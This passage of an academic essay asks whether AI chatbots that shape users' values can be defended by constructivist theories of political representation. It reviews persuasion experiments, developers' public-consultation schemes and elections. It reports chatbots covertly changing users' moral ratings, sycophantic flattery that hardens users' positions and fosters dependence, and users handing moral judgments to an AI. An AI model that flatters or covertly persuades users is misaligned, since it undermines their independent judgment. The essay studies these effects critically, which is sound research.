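These effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, 2,782 participants rated the issues again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

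So a chatbot with instructions to persuade can change a policy attitude more than skilled people can in a written conversation, but most of the change is gone within a year. Saward counts acceptance as democratic support only if it is ongoing, so much of the agreement in these experiments would not qualify, however freely people gave it. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked with each persuader for about 15 minutes, and people with other things to do might stop much sooner. But no participant talked with the same system daily for months, as many users now do, and nobody knows whether repetition would make the effect last.

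### Appeals to values

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that appeal to the user's values. The researchers asked 336 Americans how much the government should spend on defence, on an eight-point scale, before and after talking to one of three chatbots. One argued for cuts and one for increases. Both appealed to fiscal conservatism without naming it, and the researchers meant the facts to be the same throughout. The third chatbot stayed neutral.

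Preferred spending fell by 0.44 points among people who talked with the chatbot that argued for cuts, rose by 0.18 among those whose chatbot argued for increases, and fell by 0.25 among those who talked with the neutral chatbot. Only the group whose chatbot argued for increases differed reliably from the neutral group, so the study supports a modest effect in one direction, on one policy.

Wise and colleagues conclude that value-framing alone can change people's choices, but their design doesn't isolate it. They instructed both partisan chatbots to persuade the user. The study would need a fourth chatbot, one that argued for cuts or increases without appealing to values, to show whether the framing or the arguing changed people's choices. The study also measured spending preferences rather than values. Someone who already dislikes waste may change her mind about the budget after hearing that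 the military wastes money, while her dislike of waste stays the same.

The study also reports that chatbots at odds with a user's values often backfired and hardened her position, but this finding is weaker than it looks. Among liberals who talked with the chatbot that favoured more spending, the researchers count 32 of 62 as backfires, but they also report that these people kept their original preference. Among conservatives, 12 of the 35 who talked with the chatbot that favoured cuts chose higher spending, compared with 9 of the 35 who talked with the neutral one. Many participants plainly resisted a chatbot they disagreed with, some by swearing at it, which is relevant to whether users can refuse. It's less clear that the chatbots pushed many of them towards the opposite view.

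### Moral judgments and the pull of the middle

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying values by asking people about right and wrong. They recruited 53 people through the University of Hong Kong and showed each person eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. For four scenes, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about harmless topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight scenes again.

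Among those 47, the average rating of acts that the chatbot tried to excuse fell from 7.48 before the conversation to 6.98 just after it and 6.81 two weeks later. Only 26 of them had also given a low rating that the chatbot could try to raise. Their average rating of those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Average ratings of the control scenes hardly changed. Teng and colleagues conclude that short conversations can change moral values for at least two weeks, and that the effect grows over that time.

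The way the chatbot chose its direction makes the results harder to interpret. It argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above 5, and for severity if below 5. It therefore pushed towards the middle of the scale, except when the rating was exactly 5 and it picked a direction at random. But ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway. Someone who rates an act 8 may usually think it a 7, but have been in a severe mood or pressed the wrong key. When she rates it again, she will probably be nearer her usual view. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects any group chosen for its high or low scores.

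The study's first comparison doesn't remove this problem. Teng and colleagues calculated each rating's change as a share of its starting value. In the scenes the chatbot discussed, a change counted as positive if it went in the chatbot's target direction. The control scenes had no target direction, so a rise counted as positive and a fall as negative.

Suppose that no chatbot persuades anyone, and that one rating drifts from 8 to 7 and another from 3 to 4. In the persuasion scenes both changes count in the chatbot's favour, as one eighth and one third, which average 0.23. In the control scenes the first change counts against it and the average is only 0.10, so drift alone would look like persuasion. The control averages are also misleading because they mix high ratings that drift down with low ones that drift up, and the two largely cancel.

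Teng and colleagues address the problem in a supplementary analysis that splits the control scenes into those rated above 5 and those rated below. Each group can then be fairly compared with the matching persuasion scenes, because ratings in both would drift the same way. Immediately after the conversation, ratings had changed in the persuasion scenes but not in the matching control scenes. This was true in both directions, though the result for leniency was barely significant (p = 0.045). The short-term effect is therefore probably real.

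The evidence for an effect after two weeks is weaker. Between the end of the conversation and the follow-up, high ratings in the control scenes also fell, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. Ratings in the persuasion scenes stayed roughly where the chatbot had left them, so the gap between the two narrowed. Teng and colleagues take the stable ratings as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but to show this they would need to compare how ratings in the matched scenes changed from before the conversation to the follow-up, and they don't report that comparison. For low ratings, the change after the conversation did not differ significantly between the persuasion and control scenes. There is also no good evidence that the effect grew, since ratings in the persuasion scenes did not change significantly between the conversation and the follow-up.

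The controls also don't show whether the chatbot's persuasion or simply discussing the case moved the ratings. Participants spent five minutes thinking about the manager and his relative in one condition and about cats in the other. Any conversation that brings up both sides of a case might make extreme ratings more moderate, even if it favours neither side. A better control would have been a chatbot that discussed the same scene evenly, or one that pushed some high ratings higher.

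Even the immediate effect may not be a change in values. The researchers instructed the chatbot to bring up mitigating circumstances, such as pressure on the wrongdoer, missing information, or consequences that could be undone. A participant who begins to wonder whether the manager had little choice may judge him less harshly but still object to favouritism as much as before. Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and the chatbot's influence on those ratings was small and inconsistent. Teng and colleagues note that punishment is a separate judgment from immorality, but a deeper change in a person's standards would probably have affected both.

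They also infer that participants did not notice the influence, because participants found the persuasive chatbot and the one that talked about pets equally convincing. This is weak evidence, because nobody asked participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds. If participants did not notice, their new ratings would not count as acceptance in Saward's sense, which has to be intentional.

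### Influence without instructions

Most people who talk with a chatbot have not used one instructed to change their minds. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a chatbot without such instructions. They asked 616 people in the United Kingdom whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning too far. Most participants then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views, so that putting an opinion into words could not by itself explain a difference between the groups.

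When the model was given no stance to defend, people ended up 0.37 points nearer "not far enough" than the control group. The shift was 0.96 points when the model was instructed to hold that view, and 0.38 points the other way when it was instructed to hold the opposite view. It was not told to persuade anyone in any condition. So on this subject, the model moved people about as far by default as it did when defending the position it seemed least suited to.

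The way the model argued may explain this. When it defended the view that feminism had not gone far enough, it engaged with the reasons of 83 per cent of the users who disagreed. When it defended the opposite view, it did so for only 25 per cent and tended to change the subject. Users didn't seem to notice, since they rated the conversations about equally persuasive whichever side the model took. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on people's own reports. In *DeliberationBench*, a 2026 experiment with 4,088 Americans, about 44 per cent of those who talked with a model about policy said that it had changed their views. Some of them may be wrong, as may some of those who didn't report a change.

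A chatbot can also influence people who only want information. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which summaries that popular chatbots wrote in reply to simple history questions shifted readers' social and political opinions. Dolan (2026) adds that this can happen even when the facts are correct. Historians can influence readers in the same way, since they also have to choose what to include. A developer therefore can't avoid influencing users just by never telling its model to persuade them.

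Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them, is another source of unprompted influence. In two experiments with 1,604 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic models. Sycophantic responses about a quarrel left people more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to make up. The effects persisted when people discussed their own quarrels live, but were at most half as large as when they read about invented ones. According to *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), telling users about the flattery did not protect them.

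Frantzi and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between sycophancy and changes of opinion about feminism. However, 98 per cent of the conversations in which the model had no stance contained sycophancy, leaving few without it for comparison. The topics also differ. When someone asks whether she treated her sister badly, a flattering answer is itself a moral judgment of her conduct, whereas praise for how well she expresses her views on feminism leaves those views unchanged.

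Unprompted influence therefore occurs, at least straight after a conversation. The evidence for it covers fewer topics than that for deliberate persuasion, and shows little about how long the effects last.

### Moral verdicts in ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. Unlike in an experiment, no researcher chose the topics or asked people to discuss them. A language model rated the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read them. On a test set, its ratings were almost always within one level of a human reader's.

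The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could leave a person less able to run her own life: by distorting her beliefs about reality, her value judgments or her actions. They considered a value judgment distorted if it was inauthentic, meaning that it didn't fit the person's own values, the deeper principles that guide her across many situations. Transcripts seldom reveal these values, so they measured the *potential* for distortion. For value judgments, that meant how far the user handed moral questions over to the AI.

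They graded this potential by severity. In a mild case, the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on a question of values, which may subtly influence her, but she still decides for herself. In a moderate case, she regularly treats the AI as an authority on right and wrong. In a severe case, she lets the AI make all her moral judgments and might say that she trusts only its ethical guidance.

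Anthropic, which develops Claude and employs some of the researchers, estimates that severe cases occur in about 1 in 2,100 conversations for value judgments, 1 in 1,300 for beliefs about reality and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases of each kind are much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

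The mild cases are the most relevant here. The case of the woman who asked a chatbot about moving her father into a care home is probably one, because the chatbot suggested that she gave her own health too little weight and she kept deciding for herself. In severe cases, people have stopped judging at all, which no serious account of representation would defend.

Where the potential was moderate or severe, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong". They wanted to know whether a partner was manipulative or whether they had behaved badly, and they seldom argued with the reply. This differs from the picture of AI systems influencing people against their will, and it fits the constructivists' view that people often look to others to tell them what they think. But asking for a verdict does not meet Hayat's standard, which requires testing it.

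In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher proportion of positive ratings than the rest. Pitkin's warning about governing by making people feel satisfied applies here. A developer that trains its model on such ratings may teach it to give users verdicts, and the users' approval will then prove very little.

Sharma and colleagues also searched for conversations in which distortion had actually occurred. They found cases of distorted beliefs and actions, including a group of users who sent messages the AI had written for them and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". They found no cases of distorted value judgments, but they warn against taking this as good news, because their method relied on users recognising the harm within the same conversation.

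Even with more data, the search would have been least able to detect the kind of change that the fifth premise describes. A person who regrets a judgment is comparing it with values she still holds. If a chatbot had thoroughly changed those values, she would judge by the new ones and find nothing to regret. A constructivist would also doubt the definition, because it assumes that a person has authentic values against which a judgment can be inauthentic. Disch denies that anyone can separate the part of our opinions that is really our own. This objection doesn't undermine the rates, which count how often people hand over judgments, whatever their true values are, but the rates can't show that the AI changed anyone's values.

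### What the evidence leaves of the premise

No study here shows a lasting change in values. The longest follow-up concerns policy attitudes, the one study that measured moral views over time didn't report the necessary comparison, and the observations of ordinary use stop when the conversation ends. Researchers could test this better by asking people about many situations that involve the same value, including some the chatbot never mentions, and repeating the questions over months of normal use. If someone who has talked with the chatbot about the manager's relative also becomes more tolerant of favouritism in a football team or a court, more than their view of that one case has changed.

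The evidence supports a weaker premise, that AI systems change their users' policy attitudes and some of their judgments about particular acts, whether or not anyone instructs the systems to do so. That is enough to sustain the analogy with politicians, because Disch's senators and campaigners mostly win people over to particular causes, such as unleaded petrol, and constructivists thought that even this needed justification. A defender of AI systems who also tried to justify changing what people care about most deeply would be defending an effect that nobody has yet shown chatbots to have.

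## What elections supply and what could replace them for AI systems

A senator who talks her constituents into supporting a tariff can lose her seat at the next election, but users who adopt a chatbot's view have no vote on the chatbot or the company that trains it. This most obvious difference breaks the analogy only if elections supply something that the constructivist defence needs and that nothing else can supply. The lack of a vote matters most for a developer that says its model reflects the public's values.

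### What a vote does

An election authorizes someone to act for the voters and lets them remove her later. It gives each voter an equal say and sets a public date when they all judge the candidates. It also leaves a losing side that keeps arguing and will get another chance to win.

The constructivist argument doesn't require all of these. It requires people to accept a claim intentionally, which they can do by voting or, for example, by signing up to an Oxfam campaign. Removal is harder to do without, because Saward requires acceptance to be ongoing. People must therefore be able to withdraw it, and the representative must lose something when they do. If she loses nothing, outsiders can't tell contented people from people who have given up.

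Saward thinks equal votes are an especially important way to put political equality into practice, but they are one of several ways and don't guarantee equal influence. A constructivist could therefore accept representatives who win support by other means, but would still have to explain when a whole constituency has accepted a claim that some members accept, others reject and many have never heard of. The usual answer is to count each member once, and it's hard to think of a better one.

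Elections supply a public date, which is easy to overlook. Thompson (2004), in *Election Time*, identifies three features of electoral timing: elections recur at intervals, most citizens vote on the same day, and the result stands until the next election. Thompson (2008), in *Electoral Spontaneity*, argues that voting together expresses equal respect. People who vote after hearing early results have information that earlier voters lacked, and their choices may be worth more. Voting on the same day also shows that citizens are willing to take part on equal terms. A constructivist has a further reason to value the date, because it makes people decide. Someone who would otherwise drift into agreement with a senator has to vote for or against that senator.

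For a constructivist, the most essential thing elections do is sustain an opposition. Saward's conditions require rival claims, Disch's reflexivity requires objections and replies, and defeated parties supply both. They have a reason to stay organised and to remember what the winner promised, because her victory is temporary.

### Representatives whom nobody elected

Several theorists argue that representation can be democratic without a vote. Saward argues this partly because unelected campaigners can do things that politicians can't, such as work across borders. He adds that they have to state their claims to represent people openly, since they hold no office that would imply those claims. This makes the claims easier for the people concerned to dispute.

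In *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, Laura Montanaro starts from the principle that people whom a collective decision may affect should have some say in it. She points out that electoral districts leave many of these people out, and that groups such as Oxfam and Amnesty International can identify and mobilize them. But she thinks such a group is democratic only if the affected people can also authorize and penalize it.

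*Who gets to judge?* (Nuske 2020) explains how Montanaro's test can fail. A self-appointed representative has an affected constituency, whose interests are at stake, and an authorizing constituency of members, followers and donors, who can withhold their money or support. In an association that admits only bakers, the two constituencies are the same people. In a charity that raises money in rich countries to help people in poor ones, they are mostly different people, and the charity has more reason to please its donors. The problem also arises within a group. Nuske describes Dara Strolovitch's research on 286 American women's advocacy groups, which paid more attention to issues affecting advantaged women, such as affirmative action for the highly educated, than to welfare reform.

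A developer is more like the charity than the bakers. Subscribers and business customers pay for the model, but it also affects people who have never used it. If a chatbot leads a woman to care more about her own independence and less about nursing her father, her father has a stake in what it tells her, but he has no subscription to cancel.

In *Systemic Representation*, Kuyper (2016) proposes judging unelected representatives by standards that vary with their position in the wider democratic system. He thinks this helps address the worry that representatives manipulate the constituencies they mobilize. This is plausible because a campaigner who frames an issue misleadingly does less damage where journalists, rival groups and a legislature can correct her. By the same reasoning, an unelected speaker is harder to defend where those checks are missing.

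The absence of an election doesn't settle the matter. *Making representations*, a commentary on Saward's book, argues that people who help to create their own constituents owe them more accountability than elections provide. Its example is Bono, who said in 2004 that he represented many Africans who had not asked him to, and that he hoped they were glad. According to the commentary, he should first consider whether they could speak for themselves and, if not, whether he could help them do so. Failing that, he should find out whether they like how he portrays them. A developer could reasonably be held to the same standard.

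### Urbinati's reply

Nadia Urbinati thinks this line of argument gives too little weight to voting. *Powers of Will and Opinion* (Bíba, 2024) presents her view that citizens of a democracy hold two powers. The first, *will*, begins with their votes and produces parliaments, governments and binding decisions. The second, *opinion*, is their power to argue, organise and criticise, which influences decisions without making them. She thinks the two should stay distinct but in constant communication.

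Urbinati objects that Saward places democracy almost entirely in the sphere of opinion. He treats it as something people do spontaneously when they make and judge claims, and institutions as outside constraints on it. She holds that procedures are part of how a democratic will forms. If no vote were coming, parties would have less reason to assemble programmes, and citizens would have less reason to compare them or find out what the government had done. Much of the will that an election records would never form. Constructivists should find this argument appealing, since they already believe that representation helps form what people want.

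Her other point concerns equality. When votes are counted, the voters' wealth and eloquence don't matter, but the success of claims depends on charisma and money, which people have in very different amounts. Bíba writes that unelected representation gives citizens the equal right to speak (*isegoria*) and the right to criticise the powerful (*parrhesia*), but not the equal political power that the vote gave them (*isonomia*). He also observes that people make and accept claims under dictatorships. Saward can answer that acceptance counts only in open conditions. Bíba grants that these conditions reduce the risk of manipulation, but they don't make people's power equal.

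The reply is persuasive about decisions but less so about advocacy. Oxfam can press a government for fairer trade rules, but it can't enact them. People tolerate unelected advocates partly because an advocate who is wrong about her constituents still has to convince officials whom voters can remove. A developer's decisions about its model face no similar check. If the developer decides that the model should defend assisted dying as a right, the model will do so once training succeeds, and no legislature has to agree first.

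A defender of AI systems can fairly respond that such a decision binds the model and not its users, who remain free to think what they like. The decision is therefore less binding than a law, but it has much more force than a campaign, and on Kuyper's approach the developer should presumably meet stricter standards than Oxfam does. The developer needs substitutes for the vote that can change its decisions, because arrangements that only let people comment would let them express their opinion but not exercise their will.

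### Switching provider

A user who dislikes a model's values can cancel her subscription and switch to another model without waiting for an election or needing a majority to agree with her. If the model is her personal delegate, this gives her almost everything that a power of removal should.

Users' ability to leave is a much weaker check on a developer that claims to speak for the public. People choose an assistant because it writes good code or comes with their phone, and few would leave over its view of assisted dying. Voters also have to accept or reject all of a senator's positions together, but a voter who rejects her senator over one issue doesn't lose a tool she relies on at work and two years of saved conversations. The developer may also be unable to tell the few users who leave over its views from those who leave over the price.

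A company with ten thousand paid accounts also has far more influence by leaving than a pensioner who pays nothing, whose departure might even save the developer money. The woman's father can't leave at all. Anyone who does leave gives up her influence over a model that still advises her neighbours, while a voter on the losing side can vote again at the next election. Whether or not competition between providers improves the advice people get, switching as a way of removing a representative protects the person who switches but does little for anyone else.

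### Ratings as votes

Many chatbots let users mark a reply as good or bad. Developers also pay people to choose between pairs of replies, train a second model to predict their choices, and use its predictions to train the chatbot. This process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, can look like a huge, continuous election.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) explain in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that the comparisons used to train AI systems don't record why someone preferred a reply, how strongly she preferred it, or whether she likes it for herself or thinks it would be good for everyone. The training then averages conflicting preferences into a single signal. The people who make the comparisons are often crowdworkers, technology workers or students.

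A ballot, like a rating, doesn't record reasons, but a voter knows that she is voting and what the vote is about, and she can look up the result. A user who approves of a reply because it was quick and friendly doesn't know that she may also be endorsing its view of what children owe their parents. Bíba mentions critics who think that Saward confuses feeling represented with being represented, and ratings measure at most whether users feel represented.

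Ratings also become more misleading as dissatisfied users switch to other models. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 users approve of its stance on some moral question and 40 object. If 20 of the objectors leave, approval among the remaining users rises to 75 per cent, though nobody has changed their mind. A developer that watched only its ratings would conclude that it was becoming more representative.

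Open-ended questions give different results. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed answers from PRISM, an existing survey in which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries described in their own words how an AI model should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and fewer than a quarter of respondents asked for any other single value. Those who wanted truthfulness disagreed about what it was. Some wanted expert consensus or cited sources, while others wanted all sides of a question or unpopular views they thought were being censored.

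The nearest thing in the survey to a vote on value shaping was the set of answers about influence. Only 12 people wanted an AI that was biased or tried to influence users, while 265, or 18 per cent, objected to one. Many said that the AI should leave decisions to the human.

The survey isn't a very good substitute for a vote, though. Most respondents didn't mention the subject, and the category combines political bias with attempts to persuade, which people may dislike for different reasons. Two human coders working independently agreed only moderately on which values an answer contained. A few respondents also asked for something close to moral guidance, such as an AI that encourages people to care about others. But the survey does show that a developer can't take people's use of its model as permission to change their values, since many who think about the question say no.

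### Consulting the public about a model's rules

Developers have also asked the public directly. Anthropic (2023) invited about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements and can add their own. Most statements attracted broad agreement, although the software found two distinct groups of opinion. The researchers condensed the results into 75 principles.

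*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the project's researchers turned the principles into a "constitution", a written set of rules for the model, and trained a language model to follow it. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, this model performed about as well as one trained on a standard constitution and showed less bias, especially about disability and physical appearance. So public input can change how a model behaves without making it perform worse. The project was a pilot, however, and the participants' votes did not oblige Anthropic to use the principles in its products.

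OpenAI tried a different method, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot on value-laden subjects. For each request, they ranked four possible replies and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies using the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

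The 80 per cent is not an approval rating for the Model Spec. Participants didn't review the document itself, and OpenAI chose the requests in advance. OpenAI also acknowledges that the reasoning model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so it might have agreed with people fairly often whatever the document said.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. OpenAI does acknowledge, among the study's limitations, that a largely automated process may not provide enough legitimacy.

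OpenAI's reviewers had some good reasons not to follow participants' preferences. Participants ranked replies to particular requests, and OpenAI notes that they did not necessarily consider wider dangers such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. Elected legislators also override their constituents when they see a danger that the constituents have missed, but unlike OpenAI's reviewers, they have to defend that decision at the next election.

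OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. The company says that many changes since the first release came from public feedback. The Model Spec is also public, which meets Saward's demand for explicit claims better than a rating system does. In Urbinati's terms, though, the public has a share in opinion while the staff keep the will. Such consultation can help a developer understand what people value, but it doesn't authorize the developer to act on that understanding.

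### Citizens' assemblies and watchdogs

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot to hear evidence, discuss an issue and reach a recommendation. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, set up Alignment Assemblies to find ways for the public to shape AI development, and Anthropic's pilot grew out of that work. An assembly could supply three things that ratings can't: an equal chance of selection for everyone in the pool, dated proceedings with a published result, and time for members to think.

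The pool can also include people who don't use the model, such as the woman's father. This is probably the strongest argument for assemblies here, because it brings Montanaro's two constituencies closer together. But it is hard to decide how wide the pool should be. Anthropic consulted Americans about a chatbot, and if a model has users in Nigeria and Japan, its developer arguably ought to answer to people there too. Since no law defines the constituency, as it does for a parliament, the developer has to choose one and may choose people who agree with it.

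Members of an assembly don't face voters either, so someone who dislikes their recommendation can't remove them. People who weren't selected by the lottery haven't agreed to the result just because they had a chance of being chosen. An assembly is therefore better at giving people an equal chance of a say than at authorizing anyone to decide for them. Unless the developer commits in advance to following the recommendation, an assembly is only a more thoughtful kind of consultation.

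Assemblies disband, so another body has to act as the opposition. A permanent watchdog could examine proposed changes to a model's rules, demand reasons for them and publicise users' objections. The danger is that it will depend on the developer. Saward cites research on a series of national elected bodies for Aboriginal Australians, which failed partly because the government had created and funded them and partly because they had too little connection with Aboriginal communities. A users' council that a developer appoints and funds would have the same weakness from the start.

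Saward also mentions Philippe Schmitter's proposal to give every citizen vouchers to fund interest groups. A similar scheme might work for AI systems, with each user directing an equal, small share of the developer's revenue to a watchdog of her choice and rival watchdogs competing for it. Richer users would then have no more influence than others, and the developer could not choose its own critics. Non-users would need vouchers as well. Saward would probably be wary, because he fears that making informal representatives official cuts them off from the people who gave them their force. His concern is a reason to leave room for critics outside the scheme, but it hardly justifies rejecting the scheme altogether.

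### When the system has already persuaded its judges

All these substitutes rely on people's judgement of the system, and the system may have shaped that judgement. If a chatbot gradually persuades its users that its moral views are sensible, their high ratings and favourable survey answers will partly be a result of that persuasion.

Senators also shape the approval they receive. If shaped approval were worthless, every incumbent's re-election would be worthless too. Bíba, following Robert Goodin's view that manipulation undermines resistance, offers a better place to draw the line, at influence that weakens people's ability to question and restrain the person exercising it. A chatbot could make users more relaxed about care homes while leaving them able to object to its advice. It would be more worrying if they stopped noticing bad advice.

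Incumbents can shape voters, but elections limit the advantage this gives them. Because the ballot is secret, a voter can accept a senator's favours, appear to agree with her speeches and still vote against her. A user's rating of a chatbot, by contrast, usually goes to the developer straight from the user's account. Voters also vote at the same time and the count is public, so they learn how many others share their doubts, while a user who dislikes a chatbot's answer may assume she is the only one. Finally, elections are contested, so a rival also shapes the voters by spending months telling them what the incumbent left out.

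Incumbents also shouldn't control the terms of the contest. Thompson argues that holding elections at regular intervals requires district boundaries to be drawn independently of the legislature. Sitting politicians would otherwise have an interest in choosing their own voters. Developers currently choose the participants, questions and date of their own consultations. An outside body could choose all three, so this may be the easiest difference between a consultation and an election to fix.

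That body could also check how much the model had influenced its judges. It might compare long-standing users with similar people who had never used the model, or survey people before they first used it and again a year later. Neither comparison is perfect, because people who disliked the model may have stopped using it. Waiting for the influence to wear off would not always help either. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than half of GPT-4o's effect on policy attitudes had faded after a month, but people who use a chatbot every day don't spend a month away from it.

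### A dispute about ageing parents

Suppose an assistant used to set out both sides when people asked whether adult children should look after their ageing parents at home. After an update, it usually says they have no such duty. Some users notice, compare answers online and complain. The developer replies that, according to its surveys, most people agree with the new answer. That reply is a representative claim, and the users are disputing it.

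Users first need to know whether the developer intended the change in the model's behaviour. OpenAI says that training can accidentally teach a model behaviour that conflicts with its Model Spec, and that it treats this as a serious bug. A published rule therefore gives users something to point to. If the rule requires the model to present both sides and it doesn't, they have a strong complaint, and the developer may fix the fault.

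If the developer meant to change the answer, users who object can do much less about it. They can cancel, but most won't. They can rate the new answers badly, but sons and daughters who feel relieved of a burden will rate them well, and their parents won't rate them at all. They can fill in a feedback form, which the developer's staff will weigh against other considerations. No one has a standing right to reply in defense of the old answer, and there is no scheduled date on which the developer must defend the new one.

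A senator who reversed her position on elder care would have a harder time. Her opponent would quote her old speeches. The parents, who tend to vote, could vote against her, and their votes would count as much as their children's. She might still persuade most of her constituents that she was right, in which case a constructivist would see nothing wrong with her victory.

To give its critics something closer to this, the developer could announce such changes in advance and keep the old version available for comparison. If enough people objected, an independent body would choose a few hundred people by lot, including elderly people who don't use the model. They would compare how both versions answered the same questions, hear from an advocate for each version, and vote in secret. The objectors would choose one of the advocates. The developer would publish the result and follow it for two years,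 after which the losing side could reopen the question.

This would supply an equal say within the panel, a public moment of judgement and a lasting opposition. It would let people overturn a decision, though not remove the developer that made it. Authorization would remain the weak point, since almost everyone would have had only a chance of being selected, not a vote. The procedure could also handle only a few disputes a year, while a model's answers reflect positions on thousands of questions, so objectors would have to choose which ones to contest. Above all, the procedure would depend on the developer keeping its promise. The developer would still train the model, and unless a regulator or court could enforce the result, it could restore its preferred answer in the next update.

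## No rival speaker inside the conversation

A panel that hears an advocate for each version of an assistant can compare their arguments, but a woman who asks the assistant about care for her father hears only its answer. If the answer leaves out the case for looking after him at home, no one else is in the conversation to raise it. A senator who made a similar omission would have an opponent eager to point it out.

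Constructivists rely on a representative's opponent more than other theorists do. They no longer use citizens' prior wishes as a benchmark, so citizens need rival claims to compare a representative's claims against. When a senator describes her state as threatened by immigration and her opponent describes it as strained by high rents, voters learn that each description was a choice. They also have an alternative if they reject one of them.

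### Where the rival has to be

These legitimacy conditions don't require rivals to speak in the same room. A rally or a canvasser's visit usually presents only one side. Saward asks that people have many places and times to hear claims, and a voter who hears the senator on Monday and her opponent on Thursday has had that chance. A chatbot's user may likewise hear a contrary view from another company's chatbot, her brother, a newspaper or her church. So the lack of a rival inside the conversation leaves a legitimacy condition unmet only if nothing outside it challenges the chatbot's claims as an opponent would.

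Political scientists have studied framing, which means presenting an issue so as to stress one consideration. Describing an estate tax as double taxation, for example, increases opposition to it. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman asked adults and students how to manage urban growth and whether to let an extremist group hold a rally. Some participants read a frame for only one side, and others read frames for both. They also varied how often the frames appeared and how strong they were, which they had checked beforehand.

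A frame's strength mattered more than its repetition, so a strong frame could prevail over a weak one that appeared more often. A weak argument sometimes backfired when people read it next to a strong one. Competition reduced the influence of frames but did not eliminate it.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the same researchers varied the interval between messages. Opposing messages neutralised each other when people received them together. When the messages were days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about the messages as they received them held on to their first opinion. The same two arguments can therefore leave someone with different opinions depending on when she hears them.

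Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) point out that most framing research looks at a single moment, although campaigns go on for months. Another weakness is that participants usually read whatever the researchers give them. When Druckman and his co-authors let people choose what to read about health care policy, early frames dominated and people rejected later ones. An opponent may therefore achieve little if people can avoid her, even if her arguments are easy to find.

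These experiments used short texts on single policies. Opposing arguments may also neutralise each other without the reader having weighed either, which isn't the same as judging well. Still, the results suggest that a contrary view heard days later is an imperfect substitute for one heard the same day. An assistant consulted every day has an advantage either way, because its user often hears its view before anyone else's and returns to it afterwards. The legitimacy conditions require contrary views to reach the user while she is still making up her mind, though these need not come from a rival in the conversation.

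Her brother could argue the other side, though AI systems have out-argued trained debaters. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each conversation had either an AI persuader or a human one, so the results don't show how listeners would respond if the two argued in front of them. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the conversations. Her brother has no such restriction and could ask another chatbot for counter-arguments. He also knows their father, which may matter more than skill in debate.

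A user who regularly talks with other people may therefore hear enough dissent without designers having to supply it. But someone who is isolated, or who asks the AI about things she would never mention to her family, may hear none. Competition between providers is attractive partly because it could protect her too.

### Competition among biased advisers

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user can do well with several AI systems when none of them shares her aims. They model this as a game in which a user, Alice, must choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts she can't observe. Several providers have information about those facts that she lacks, though she may also know things they don't. Each provider sets a rule in advance for how its system will respond at every point in a conversation, much as a company fixes a model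 when it releases it. Alice knows these rules, talks privately with every system for a limited number of rounds, and then acts.

Her action also matters to the providers. Each has its own utility function, which gives a value between 0 and 1 to every combination of action and facts. Each picks the rule that serves it best given the others' rules, and the game is in Nash equilibrium when no provider can do better by changing its rule alone. Collina and colleagues compare Alice's result in equilibrium with what she would get from one perfectly aligned adviser, whose utility function is the same as hers.

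The comparison comes out well if Alice's utility function lies close to the *convex hull* of the providers' functions, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Formally, there must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and every state of the facts y

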